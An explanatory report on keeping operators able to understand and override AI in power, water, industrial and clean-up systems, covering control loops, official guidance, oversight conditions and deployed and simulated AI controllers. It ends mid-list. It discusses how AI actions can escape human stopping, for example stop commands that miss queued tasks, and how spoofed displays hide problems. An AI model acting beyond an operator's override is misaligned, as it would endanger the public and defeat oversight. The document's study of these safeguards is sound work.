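# Keeping Humans Able to Understand and Override AI That Manages Infrastructure and Environmental Resources

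## What does it take for people to be able to override an AI system that runs infrastructure?

Power grids, water works and industrial plants depend on operational technology (OT), the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment such as pumps, valves and breakers. Much of this equipment has run automatically for decades, and its owners are now adding artificial intelligence, sometimes to advise control-room staff and sometimes to change settings directly. An override is a human decision that stops, replaces or limits what such a system is doing. A vendor can easily supply an override button, but whether operators can recognise when to press it and keep the service running afterwards depends on equipment, staffing and training. Few studies have directly examined AI in infrastructure control rooms, and most research on people supervising machines comes from aviation, medicine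 and older industrial automation.

### From the pump to the operator's screen

In a town's water system, for example, a pump pushes treated water into the mains. A sensor on the outlet pipe measures the pressure and sends the reading to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small rugged computer in the pumping station. The controller stores a target pressure, called the setpoint, which might be 4 bar. If the sensor reads 3.6 bar, the controller calculates a gap of 0.4 bar and speeds up the motor. As the pressure rises, the gap closes and the motor slows. A common rule for this, proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control, calculates the correction from the current gap, the sum of past gaps and the rate at which the gap is changing.

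NIST, the US standards institute, calls this arrangement a control loop in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023). Loops can be nested, so the pressure target may come from a slower loop that tracks the level in a reservoir. The guide gives cycle times from milliseconds to minutes.

The operator usually works away from the pump and monitors it through SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), software for watching and controlling remote equipment. A server in the control centre collects the station's readings at fixed intervals, every 5 or 60 seconds in NIST's example, and can send back a new setpoint. The operator therefore sees a recent reading, not a live one, and a command has to pass through the server, the communications link and the PLC before the motor changes speed. Many field devices can also act on their own programming, without instructions from the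 control centre.

Operators do not and could not approve each change in a pump's motor speed. According to NIST, automatic controllers are used partly because some processes need a speed and regularity that people cannot reliably provide. Operators gave up moment-to-moment control of pumps long before AI arrived, but they kept the choice of setpoints, the power to start and stop the pump, and a manual mode in which people control the equipment completely.

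### Where AI can enter

An advisory AI recommends actions that a person must carry out or approve. For example, it might read the station's data, forecast tonight's demand and recommend lowering the setpoint to 3.5 bar to save electricity. A closed-loop AI changes setpoints or equipment without approval of each action. It can write the new setpoint directly into the controller, while the conventional loop continues to hold the pressure at that setpoint. Or it can be the direct controller, replacing the PID rule and setting the motor's speed from moment to moment. Control engineers use "closed loop" more broadly for any controller that corrects itself from feedback, including an ordinary PID controller with no AI.

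When an operator takes control back from an AI, what remains in place depends on the AI's role. If the AI only gives advice, the operator can ignore it. If it chooses setpoints, the PLC still holds a pressure after the AI is disconnected, though perhaps a poor one for the time of day. If it controls a pump directly, disconnecting it leaves the pump with no controller unless engineers kept the old one in place.

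Engineers often use the Purdue model to describe where such systems sit in an industrial site. This 1990s scheme sorts the site's computers into levels by their distance from the physical equipment. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), voluntary guidance from the US cybersecurity agency and eight partner agencies, lists established and potential uses of AI at each level.

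| Purdue level | At the waterworks | AI uses that CISA lists |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Pressure sensor, pump motor, valves | Source of data for training models and spotting deviations |
| 1: local controllers | The PLC in the pumping station | Small pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or maintain a known safe state |
| 2: local supervision | SCADA and the operator's screen | Early warning of equipment faults |
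| 3: site-wide supervision | The archive of past readings | Maintenance forecasts, recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Planning, billing, corporate computers | Language models and AI agents for business processes, threat detection |

The levels also determine which computers may exchange data. NIST advises firewall rules that allow connections only between neighbouring levels, so that a machine on the office network cannot command a pump. An AI service that writes setpoints from a vendor's cloud needs a path down through every level. CISA prefers designs that push data out of the OT network and give outside systems no standing access into it. If such a path exists, the AI's command passes through several machines on its way to the motor, and the operator needs to know at which machine a stop takes effect.

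CISA is more wary of AI that directly influences control than of AI that makes recommendations, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. It advises owners to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, and says that large language models "almost certainly" should not make safety decisions in these plants.

An AI that runs a hazardous plant should have no access to the plant's safety instrumented system. This is a separate automatic system, with its own sensors, logic and shut-off devices, that brings the plant to a safe state when a physical limit is crossed. According to NIST, such systems are typically found in chemical works, refineries and nuclear plants; a pumping station might have only an independent pressure switch that cuts power to the motor at 7 bar. Engineers keep the safety system separate so that a failure of the ordinary controls cannot disable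 it. If the two shared a sensor or a processor, one fault could cause a dangerous pressure and also keep the safety system from detecting it. Some newer designs let the two systems communicate, but the safety functions must still meet the same international standard.

People still need to be able to override the AI when a safety system of this kind is in place, because the system responds only to limits that engineers fixed in advance. If the AI holds the mains at 3.5 bar all night, within the allowed range, while the reservoir drains, no pressure switch will trip. A person has to notice that the reservoir level is falling.

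### In, on and out of the loop

A person is in the loop when they approve each action. For example, the model proposes a pressure of 3.5 bar, and nothing changes until the operator accepts. A person is on the loop when they supervise and can intervene, as when the model changes the setpoint every 15 minutes while the operator watches and can stop it. A person is out of the loop when they neither approve the actions nor supervise closely enough to intervene in time, as when a model inside the PLC adjusts the motor and the operator learns of it from the next morning's log.

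The meaning of "human in the loop" varies. CISA applies it both to recommendations that go through a plant's normal procedure for approving changes and to intervention points that engineers add to an AI that is already updating control logic. A utility that promises a human in the loop could therefore mean that a person approves every setpoint or that the AI pauses when the pressure leaves a safe range. Such labels also describe only a person's formal role, so an operator who accepts forty recommendations a shift without reading them still counts as in the loop.

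### Four conditions for effective oversight

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. They argue that an overseer is effective if and only if that person has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. A person in the loop can lack any of these even when a pump's override button works as designed.

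Causal power means that the person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. Sterz and colleagues contrast it with "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that malfunctions. A person can also lack causal power when nothing is broken. Suppose the AI has already queued six pump starts for the night on the SCADA server. The operator presses "AI off" and the indicator on the screen turns grey, but the pump still starts at two in the morning because the button stopped only new decisions. The stop command must also cancel tasks already in the queue, as Water Online's trade article *A Water Utility's AI Stop Command Must Reach Every Pending Task* argues. People can also lose causal power if the chance to intervene lasts only a moment.

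Epistemic access means knowing enough, though not everything, about what the system is doing, what the risks are, and what each possible intervention would do. If the outlet sensor drifts and reads 4 bar when the true pressure is 2.5, the AI and the operator both rely on the wrong reading. The display looks normal, so nobody has a reason to intervene. An attacker can create the same situation deliberately. Eurasia Review's *The Cyberattack That Matters Most May Never Steal A File*, an opinion piece, describes a hypothetical intruder who changes a controller setting while the operator's display stays normal. It also cites an April 2026 US government advisory on real attacks in which intruders altered what operators saw. Those attacks led to disruption and financial losses but no catastrophic physical failure.

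*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) builds on the four conditions and divides the problem of knowing further. The right information has to be available, and the overseer has to notice it and interpret it correctly. At the pump, there may be no second gauge, or there may be one whose alarm is in a list of forty. Or the operator may see the pressure fall at six in the morning and attribute it to breakfast demand when a main has burst. These problems need different fixes, and better explanations from the AI would help mainly with the last. For the first, CISA suggests training staff to check the AI's output against other sensors and their own senses.

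Sterz and colleagues define self-control as the ability to decide on a course of action and follow through with it. They count even some reflexes, such as when a worker slams a stop button to save a colleague from a robot. Severe lack of sleep, intoxication or a seizure can take self-control away, and so can boredom. Their example is a person who oversees a fleet of driverless vehicles in a job so uneventful that any normal mind would wander. An operator who spends a night shift watching a pump that the AI runs well is in much the same position. If the operator's attention lapses, the fault lies in the design of the job, and telling the operator to concentrate harder will not fix it.

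A person has fitting intentions when they want to reduce the risk while giving other interests their due weight. An operator whose manager judges them on the electricity bill has a reason not to override an energy-saving AI. Sterz and colleagues suggest that requiring a report after every override may also deter people who expect to have no good explanation, although having to explain themselves can make people more attentive.

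People overseeing an AI can also lose motivation. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), four groups of three people had 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of student tests, with two exercises of 41 answers each. Participants often tried to check every test and found this ineffective and frustrating. This small study of grading suggests a risk in oversight work, but it did not measure motivation in control rooms.

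Under the definition that Sterz and colleagues adopt, causal power, epistemic access and self-control also make a person morally responsible for an outcome. They therefore equate effectiveness with moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. So a utility that gives an operator a misleading screen or a button that doesn't work cannot fairly blame the operator for a resulting flood. Gaube and colleagues call this an illusion of human control, in which people carry the responsibility without the means to prevent harm. People in that position seem to sense it. In the drone-oversight study in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to the crash than participants who had one. These feelings don't establish how well people oversee.

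The formula is less convincing in unusual cases. An operator who arrives drunk lacks self-control, so on a literal reading they bear no responsibility for missing an alarm, but most people would still blame them because of the drinking. The larger gap is that the conditions are a matter of degree, and Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much of each is enough. For the pump, that depends largely on the physical system. An operator can take an hour to work out what is wrong if the town has a full reservoir, but an hour is far too long if the pump feeds the mains directly.

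### Override and fallback

Suppose all four conditions hold, and the operator sees the reservoir falling, understands that the AI is the cause, and switches it off. The town still needs water, so the service needs a fallback, a way to run without the AI, by conventional automation or by hand.

The Mail & Guardian opinion column *The Best AI System Is Not the One That Never Fails* distinguishes override, a person's ability to stop or overrule the machine, from fallback, the organisation's ability to keep doing its essential work afterwards. If operators no longer practise the task, other sources of information have disappeared, and every procedure assumes that the AI is available, switching it off may only take away something people depend on.

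Whether a fallback counts as part of causal power depends on how broadly the risk is defined. A stop button prevents the AI from draining the reservoir, but without a fallback it does little to prevent the town from losing its water. Sterz and colleagues distinguish pseudo-options from options that are real but unattractive, such as halting a whole production line. Stopping the only pump is a real option, but an operator who knows that it will leave the town without water will put it off, perhaps for too long.

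Both sets of official guidance call for a fallback mode for the override button to activate. NIST recommends that a plant be able to step down from full automation to an emergency mode with less automation and more work for operators, and from there to manual operation. CISA recommends that any process that uses AI have a mechanism that returns it to conventional automation or manual control. For the pump, conventional automation might be a fixed daily schedule stored in the PLC, which would waste some electricity but require little work from operators at three in the morning. The controller should not silently keep the AI's last setpoint, since that setpoint was the original problem.

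Manual control requires far more of the operator, who has to know the level in the reservoir, what demand will be at six o'clock, and how quickly the pump can change speed without sending a damaging surge through the pipes. Gaube and colleagues say a handover is safe only if the person has situation awareness, which means knowing the state of the system, what it means and what will happen next. Someone who has watched the AI do the work for a year may have lost that knowledge or never acquired it, a problem the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described for industrial automation in 1983. The useful measure is the time to safe manual control, from when the AI is switched off until people are holding the system stable within its limits.

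Overriding an AI system also requires available staff. MeriTalk's *Compute Demand Raises Stakes for Water Utility Cybersecurity* (2026) reports an estimate from Philip Stupak, a former US assistant national cyber director, that small American water utilities typically have one to three technical employees, who cover several roles and rely heavily on contractors. Stupak was talking about defence against hackers, but the same few people would be needed to operate the pumps. At a utility of that size, the person who switches off the AI at night may also have to drive to the pumping station.

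## What do AI systems control today in power, water and environmental clean-up?

In published examples from power grids, AI mostly makes forecasts and gives advice. Two American sewage plants are piloting advisory AI, and one research team has tested AI control of chlorine in drinking water, but only in a simulator. The clearest case of an AI that moves valves without approval is at a chemical plant in Japan, where it has run for more than four years.

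### Power grids

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) balances supply and demand for about 90 percent of the state's electricity load. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes two tools the operator now uses that learn patterns from data. One forecasts how much charge the grid's batteries hold, individually and in total. The other forecasts demand from large flexible loads, which are big customers that can change their consumption quickly. Both update every hour and forecast two hours, a day and a week ahead. The main forecast averages the results of seven models, and a separate neural network adds a forecast for some extreme weather.

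ERCOT's staff use these forecasts to analyse problems in the electricity market. As ERCOT describes them, neither tool starts a generator or discharges a battery. A forecast can still affect the grid through the people who rely on it. If the battery tool overstated the charge available for the evening peak, for example, an operator might keep too few power plants ready. An operator who distrusts the forecast needs another estimate but doesn't need another way to control the grid.

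ERCOT also lists market anomaly detection among its deployed uses, although in its detailed account it describes the learning-based tool as still in development. The tool will look for bad input data in the software that calculates how much each plant should generate. ERCOT's current checks follow fixed rules, and some errors could go unnoticed for more than six months.

ERCOT's list of what it might do later is much longer, and includes predicting plant breakdowns, tracing the source of oscillations and speeding up the calculations behind safe operation. ERCOT also suggests that language models could recommend emergency measures such as load shedding (cutting off some customers to save the rest of the grid). This would still be advisory AI, but an operator in an emergency would have little time to check the advice. ERCOT calls its assessment of the listed applications preliminary. It attributes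 slow adoption partly to the difficulty of explaining what the models do. Its data are also scattered and incomplete, few of its staff are trained in machine learning, and security standards restrict its use of cloud computing.

The same emphasis on decision support appears in CIGRE's *The impact of the growing use of machine learning/Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of work by an international association of power engineers. Its working group chose five uses for their maturity and the industry's interest in them:

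- forecasting renewable generation
- assessing whether the grid would remain stable after a disturbance
- managing alarms and drafting reports
- inspecting equipment from images
- managing congestion on overloaded lines

Congestion management comes closest to control, because the AI's output can be a specific switching action. For example, the GridOptions tool suggests such actions to operators at the Dutch grid company TenneT. Alarm management also deserves caution, because an AI that ranks alarms influences which problems the operator notices, even though it does not control any breakers.

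The US Energy Department wants AI to play a larger part in the power grid. Its Genesis Mission, a national programme to speed up research with AI, includes a challenge covering grid planning, new connections, operations and security. The department aims to make decisions in these areas 20 to 100 times faster. Its *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026) lists 278 projects chosen in July 2026, though selection does not guarantee funding.

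*AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) describes the programme's grid tools, which are meant to help manage operations, speed up connection studies and support operators in real time. Two of the projects are about planning. Arizona State University leads one, a tool for comparing future scenarios (ASU News, *ASU awarded DOE Genesis Mission grant for electrical grid reliability research*, 2026). Brookhaven National Laboratory leads the other, GridFM, a $14.2 million, three-year project whose model should run a billion simulations of new demand in a day (ExecutiveGov, *BNL to Lead Development of AI-Based Electric Grid Model*). Engineers can check a planning result before anyone builds a power line, so planning mistakes are much easier to catch than mistakes in live control.

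The programme's largest award is for work closer to operations. The American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear is prominent in Genesis Mission projects* reports that the $60 million Prometheus project, led by Idaho National Laboratory, aims to use AI to design, license, build and operate nuclear reactors. The plans include "human-in-the-loop workflows", a label that can mean several things.

Pacific Northwest National Laboratory is also testing AI for grid operators with Amazon Web Services. AZoM's *PNNL Utilizes Neuro-Symbolic AI to Manage Rapid Data Center Loads* describes software that combines machine learning with explicit knowledge of how electricity behaves. It could, for example, help an operator decide where to shut off power during a wildfire. The researchers are running their scenarios in the laboratory's control centre and present the software as an aid to human oversight.

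### Water

A water utility could give AI several different jobs. In sewage treatment, blowers push air into tanks so that bacteria can break down waste, and an AI could recommend or set the target oxygen level. It could also adjust chemical doses, hold stormwater back in sewers, or choose how much water to release from a reservoir.

Wastewater Digest reports on a 31-month project to turn treatment-plant data into real-time guidance for operators. The engineering firm Stantec leads it with the Water Research Foundation, and the pilots will run at WSSC Water's Piscataway plant and Prince William Water's H.L. Mooney plant. The tools should help staff keep the process stable and find the cause of problems, and staff remain responsible for acting on the advice. These two pilots are weak evidence about other utilities, which can connect an AI to their blowers, sewer gates or reservoir controls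 without announcing it.

Researchers have gone further with chlorine, although only in simulation. Chlorine kills microbes in the pipes but decays as it travels, and too much forms by-products that studies have linked to cancer. A dose injected now may reach a distant tap hours later, and the delay changes with demand. *Optimizing Chlorination in Water Distribution Systems via Surrogate-assisted Neuroevolution* (Monsia, Young and colleagues, 2026) presents a closed-loop controller for five injection stations in one simulated network. The controller reads 17 chlorine sensors and two flow meters, and can change the doses every five minutes.

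The team used EPANET, a standard simulator of water networks. Because EPANET is too slow for millions of trials, they trained a neural network to imitate it. They then tested 350 small controllers at a time on the imitation, kept the better ones, and combined and altered them to produce the next generation, for 100 generations. They ran the best controllers in EPANET and used the results to improve the imitation for the next round.

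The selection process rewarded controllers that kept chlorine within limits, spread it evenly, used little of it and avoided abrupt changes. It did not reward low infection risk directly, because this risk depends on random contamination events, which the controller cannot see. The researchers measured infection risk afterwards, in a three-day scenario kept out of training. Lower scores are better in every column, and the study uses its own units.

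| Strategy | Violations of chlorine limits | Chlorine used | Infection risk |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Constant low dose, 0.3 mg/L | 0.114 | 1,296 | 5.160 |
| Constant high dose, 250 mg/L | 0.840 | 1,080,000 | 3.612 |
| Standard reinforcement learning | 0.114 | 3,637 | 5.160 |
| Evolved controller | 0.463 | 484,300 | 3.627 |

The evolved controller matched the high dose on infection risk while using less than half the chlorine and causing about 45 percent fewer violations. Compared with the low dose, it cut infection risk by 30 percent but scored four times worse on violations. Random doses of up to 250 mg/L broke the limits slightly less than the evolved controller did, but with higher infection risk and far more abrupt changes. The standard method, which learns by trial and error, injected almost no chlorine by the end. *Smarter Chlorination* (2026), published by Cognizant, whose laboratory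 took part in the research, says the new method found strategies that kept chlorine safe while reducing cost, but the scores support this only in comparison with the high dose.

These results come from one network and one short test scenario. Monsia and colleagues call for simulations lasting months or years, and for tests on other networks. They say experiments on a working water system are impossible because people depend on it. They also say the problem is too complex for people to control by hand. If they are right about that, a real version of this system would need an automatic fallback. The simplest would be a constant dose, and the table roughly shows what a town would lose by switching to it.

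### Industry

In 2022, Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of industrial control systems, put a learning controller on a real distillation column, a tower that separates liquids by their boiling points. Yokogawa's partner was the chemical company JSR, whose synthetic-rubber business became ENEOS Materials that April. The column purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. Operators had to keep the liquid at the right level and the product pure, while using as much waste heat as possible to save steam. Rain or snow could upset the balance. Conventional controllers had not managed this, so operators adjusted two valves by hand about every 15 minutes.

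The AI uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trying actions and receiving a score for the results. Letting it experiment on the plant would have been dangerous, so the companies trained it on a simulator. According to Yokogawa (2022), they then checked its choices against past operating records and live data, and asked whether veteran operators were satisfied with its instructions. A six-month trial came next, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a Yokogawa-sponsored account of a 2026 conference talk by ENEOS manager Yoshiro Sakura. During the trial, the AI recommended valve settings, and operators reviewed them and typed in the ones they accepted.

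The companies let the AI operate the valves directly only after that. It ran the column for 35 days (840 hours) in January and February 2022 while people monitored it. Sakura said that operators never had to take over and that all the product met its specification. It also said the AI was "never the only safety barrier". The engineers had put fixed limits on the AI's actions and kept the plant's alarms and interlocks, which block an action unless certain conditions hold.

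ENEOS Materials formally adopted the system in March 2023, after almost a year of operation, and Sakura reported in 2026 that the model had caused no problems in more than four years. Yokogawa (2023) reports a 40 percent saving in steam, but a footnote limits this to the steam that operators had previously used to hold the liquid level. The comparison is also with manual control, so it does not show how a better conventional controller would have performed. These figures come from the companies themselves, which had good reason to present the project favourably, but four years of routine production are still much stronger evidence than a three-day simulation.

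These are good results for the AI's reliability, but 35 days without a manual takeover provide no evidence about how well a takeover would go. Control Global reports that operators can stop the AI and return to conventional control. On this column, conventional control depended on people adjusting the two valves day and night, so they would presumably have to do that again after an override. Neither Yokogawa's 2022 and 2023 announcements nor Control Global's article gives the time needed to return to safe manual control. The production manager quoted in both announcements said that the industry was losing its experienced plant staff. If a company adopts AI for that reason, its ability to fall back on manual control may weaken every year.

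Yokogawa has since moved to a larger process, acid gas removal, which uses a liquid called amine to strip hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide from natural gas. Yokogawa (2025) announced that several coordinated AI agents were directly controlling this process at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Aramco and Yokogawa announce major AI milestone* describes a three-phase rollout that began with training in a simulator and connected the AI to the existing control system so that its safety functions still apply. Cook (2025) reports that the process used 10 to 15 percent less amine and steam and about 5 percent less electricity, but Hydrocarbon Engineering describes the system as still under detailed evaluation.

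An override is more complicated with several agents than it was on the column. If an operator switches off one agent, the others may keep acting as though it were still working, so the operator needs to know whether to stop one agent or all of them. Closed-loop AI is also used outside the process industries, for example to cool Google's data centres.

### Environmental clean-up

Clean-up sites have plenty of equipment that an AI could control. Pumps draw up contaminated groundwater for treatment, and extraction systems pull vapours out of polluted soil. At landfills, valves regulate the suction that collects gas from buried waste. Mine operators add chemicals to neutralise acidic water. Most of these jobs involve setpoints that an AI could recommend or change.

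The evidence on environmental clean-up shows interest in AI research but not deployment. Grantable's *The Genesis Mission* reproduces a call for applications in which the US Energy Department's Office of Environmental Management, which cleans up former nuclear weapons sites, invites AI research alongside other offices. Awards range from $500,000 to $5 million, and applications close on December 17, 2026. The call does not establish that AI controls any equipment at those sites, though landfill or mine operators could already be using AI controllers without publicizing it.

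The examples compare as follows.

| Sector and task | Authority given to the AI | What remains if people switch it off | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power: forecasts of battery charge and large loads | Advice, in use | Operators still control the grid, without the forecast | ERCOT |
| Power: simulations of new demand | Planning, in development | Live operation does not depend on it | ExecutiveGov |
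| Power: support during storms, fires and attacks | Advice, laboratory tests | Live operation does not depend on it | AZoM |
| Water: guidance at two sewage plants | Advice, pilot project | Operators still run the plant | Wastewater Digest |
| Water: chlorine dosing | Closed loop, simulation only | A constant dose would be the simplest option | Monsia and colleagues |
| Industry: two valves on a distillation column | Closed loop, routine use | Conventional control system, with operators setting the valves | Control Global |
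| Industry: acid gas removal | Closed loop, in use and under evaluation | Existing control system and its safety functions | Hydrocarbon Engineering |
| Clean-up: several possible tasks | Not established; research invited | Not established | Grantable |

### How common is closed-loop AI?

Surveys do not show clearly what AI controls today. CIGRE surveyed 109 participants in 26 countries, including 58 system operators, but that was in late 2022 and early 2023. The survey also grouped AI that organisations were using with AI they were only considering, so a company thinking about buying a forecasting tool could be counted alongside one whose AI operates switches. Yokogawa cites a 2021 survey in which 42 percent of 534 decision makers in manufacturing expected AI for process optimisation to have a significant effect on plant autonomy within three years, but this does not show how many plants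 had installed it.

Yokogawa based its claim that ENEOS Materials was the first in the world to adopt reinforcement learning for direct plant control on a search of public sources by the research firm IoT Analytics. Such a search would miss any company that kept its system private. Statements that nobody uses such AI could also miss private systems. ETN reports that Timo Lindfors of the IT company Advania knows of no Finnish industrial site where AI changes the OT network, the data network that connects industrial equipment, without human approval. His statement does not cover AI that adjusts a valve.

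Regulators are starting to ask utilities directly about AI. New York has audited its utilities' use of it and warned of a "growing dependency", according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*. A grid operator's own records cannot show all the AI in use on its grid. ERCOT coordinates about 1,250 generating units, but its review covers only the AI in its own operations, so it would not record a power-plant owner letting an AI control a turbine or a battery.

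## Can operators understand what the AI is doing?

Grid operators can understand an AI's recommendations fairly well when the advice arrives hours ahead, uses terms they already know and comes with a simulation of its effects. There is much less evidence about advice given during an emergency, or about AI that acts without approval.

An operator may need to understand the state of the plant, the AI's reason for an action, and the conditions in which the AI fails. Suppose an AI lowers the pressure in a town's water mains at ten in the evening. The operator may need to know that the reservoir is half full and filling, that the AI acted on a forecast of low demand overnight, and that the forecast might be unreliable in a hard frost, when pipes burst.

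An operator can have some of this knowledge without the rest. Someone who sees the reservoir draining can switch off the AI without knowing why it let the level fall. But even a perfect explanation of the AI's reasoning helps little if the level sensor is stuck at "half full".

### The state of the plant

In 1995 the engineer Mica Endsley divided situation awareness into three levels. The first is perception, when the operator notices the relevant facts, such as a water level of 2 metres in a tank. The second is comprehension, when the operator understands that 2 metres is low for the time of day and that the pump is running too slowly to refill the tank. The third is projection, when the operator foresees that the tank will be empty by five in the morning. Grid operators ask for similar help. Yousu Chen, a researcher at PNNL, the US laboratory that is testing AI for grid operators, says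 they want tools that show the current status, predict what comes next and recommend how to prepare (PNNL, 2024).

Automatic control can also hide a problem. If a main bursts, a controller that holds the pump's outlet at 4 bar will speed up the motor, so the gauge may still read 4 bar while water pours into the street. The rising flow is the clue. An ordinary PID controller also masks the burst, but the operator has only one motor to watch. An AI that adjusts six pumps and four valves together could spread its response over many small changes, none of which looks unusual.

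A display can also fail without any visible sign. This happened before the North American blackout of 14 August 2003, which cut power to about 50 million people. The US-Canada task force that investigated it found that the alarm program at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, had stopped working at 2:14 p.m. The program was not AI. The screens stayed on but no new alarms appeared, so the operators had no reason to think anything was wrong. The company's computer staff knew that servers had failed and restarted one, but did not check with the control room that the alarms were working again.

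Between 3:05 and 3:41, three high-voltage lines touched trees and shut off. Neighbouring companies phoned to report signs of trouble, but the FirstEnergy operators did not understand what the calls meant, and more than an hour passed before they realised that their computers were at fault. The regional coordinator should have provided a second view of the grid, but its analyst had switched off the automatic trigger for the software that estimates the grid's condition and forgotten to switch it back on after a repair. The task force concluded that cutting off at least 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron might have prevented the wider collapse. The operators could have done this, but they didn't know it was necessary.

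An AI that ranks or summarises alarms could fail in the same way, because an empty list looks the same whether the grid is quiet or the software has stopped. Showing the time of the latest update would help, as would a second source of information that does not depend on the same server.

New AI tools can also make it harder for operators to understand the overall situation. *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* (Koster, 2025) describes operators at the Dutch grid company TenneT searching through large amounts of information in separate systems. TenneT and other grid companies hope to bring this information together in one display, an idea they call hypervision. This would save operators a lot of cross-checking, but they might then miss a frozen screen that cross-checking could have revealed.

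### Why a learned controller is harder to read than a rule

Operators often work through a fixed series of questions. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which losing one power line would lower a substation's voltage to 80 percent of normal. The manual requires a fix within 15 minutes. The operator asks whether any nearby equipment can support the voltage, then whether a nearby generator is running, and if not, whether one can start. After requesting the start, the operator checks the voltage again. If it would still fall below 92 percent and no other generator is nearby, the operator sheds load.

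A colleague who disagrees with the result can point to the step that went wrong. They can also see what the procedure leaves out, such as a generator that takes an hour to start.

A neural network instead multiplies the input readings by numbers called weights, adds the results, passes them through simple functions, and repeats this over several layers. Training sets the weights, and engineers can print every one of them, but no single weight corresponds to a question such as "Is there a generator nearby?" A small change in the readings can also switch the recommendation without crossing any threshold that an operator would recognise. Large collections of rules can become unreadable too, so neural networks are harder to understand partly because of their size.

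### What different explanations give an operator

Engineers can add several kinds of explanation to a model that nobody can read directly. Suppose the AI at the pumping station recommends a pressure of 3.5 bar when the usual setpoint is 4 bar.

A feature attribution divides the recommendation among the inputs, for example by crediting 0.4 bar of the reduction to the demand forecast and 0.1 bar to the price of electricity. This can reveal that the AI is relying on a broken sensor, but it does not establish that 3.5 bar is safe. The division also becomes somewhat arbitrary when inputs rise and fall together, as demand and time of day do. Some attribution methods are poor guides to how the model works. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues found that certain popular methods for image recognition gave nearly the same explanations after the researchers scrambled some of the model's learned weights.

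A counterfactual describes a change in the inputs that would have changed the AI's recommendation. For example, the AI would have recommended 4 bar if the reservoir had been below 2.5 metres. An operator can compare that threshold with their own experience. But many counterfactuals are possible, and the software may pick one that could never occur, such as heavy demand with no flow.

Operators can use the AI's displayed confidence to judge how likely a recommendation is to be right only if the figure is calibrated, meaning that recommendations marked 90 percent are correct about nine times in ten. Engineers can check calibration only against cases they have data on. A neural network can display high confidence in conditions that were missing from its training data, which is when the operator most needs a warning.

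An operator can first test the AI's action in a simulation of the plant. The simulation might predict, for example, that at 3.5 bar the reservoir will be at 1.8 metres by six in the morning. This doesn't explain the AI's reason for the action, but it shows the operator what is likely to happen to the town's water, which matters more for the decision.

This also fits the way grid operators already work. *Towards an AI assistant for power grid operators* (2020) says that operators explore solutions mostly by hand and validate them in a simulator. NLR's *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025), a set of slides from a US energy laboratory, describes much the same sequence, from an alarm to a similar past case, then a simulation and finally operating instructions. The assistant in *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (2023) adds a learned model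 to this routine. When a line is about to exceed its limit, the assistant searches for several remedies and projects their effects, and the operator chooses among them. However, a simulator can represent the real plant inaccurately, and an AI trained in it may have the same errors.

None of these explanations is enough to teach an operator when the AI fails. For that, operators need to know what conditions it was trained on, how it did in tests and what mistakes it has made. Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, say an operator must know the AI's capabilities and limits, the physical system, the operator's own weaknesses and how colleagues' decisions interact. They suggest that software could alert the operator when the AI recommends a type of action it has not recommended before.

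### One operator and a neural network's advice

Wenskovitch and colleagues also tested a neural network's advice on an expert in a replica control room at PNNL. The task was contingency analysis, which means predicting what would go wrong if any single piece of equipment failed, and preparing a remedy. The tool, ACAT, listed recommended actions as text on a large monitor. It was an early prototype trained on one test grid with a fixed layout.

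The study had one participant. After a training day, he worked through seven scenarios, from easy to hard, with and without ACAT, and never saw the same one twice in a day. The researchers recorded how long he took, how much he changed on the grid and whether any violations remained. They also measured his heart rate and asked how much he trusted the tool or, in the runs without it, his printed procedures.

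He was slower with ACAT in four of the seven scenarios, and in one of the other three he remembered the solution. The difference in time was not statistically significant, and it is hard to separate from the effect of practice because he was new to the grid and generally got faster during the experiment. In five scenarios he trusted ACAT less than the procedures on every measure, by about one point on a five-point scale. He gave an average rating of only 1.86 to the statement that he understood how ACAT would assist him with his decisions.

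His complaints were mostly practical, and a feature attribution would not have fixed any of them. ACAT identified places by number, while operators know substations by name, so he had to translate each recommendation. It also proposed load shedding too often, and he solved every scenario without it. Its advice omitted common remedies, such as starting idle generators. He said interpreting the output took longer than solving the problem himself.

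The advice was still sometimes good. In one scenario of medium difficulty, he took about twice as long with ACAT but needed changes about half as large, by the researchers' score. His trust in ACAT stayed low. In the hardest scenario, where the grid was possibly one failure away from a total blackout, the simulator could not complete its contingency analysis, so he had to rely on the manual and, in one of the two runs, on ACAT. He cleared every violation with ACAT and nearly every one without it. Operators who depend on simulation to check an AI need to know what to do when the simulation fails, which may happen when the grid is in most danger.

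### Several plans instead of one answer

TenneT's GridOptions tool, already in use, gives operators a choice of plans for managing congestion. Operators can often relieve an overloaded line by changing connections inside substations so that electricity takes another route. This costs less than paying power stations to change their output, but the number of possible combinations is enormous.

Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, in *GridOptions Tool*, explain how the software finds its plans for part of the Dutch grid with nine controllable substations:

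1. It estimates the flow on every line for each permitted layout and each period of the next day, both with all equipment working and after the loss of any one item.
2. It favours layouts that stay within the limits for a long time.
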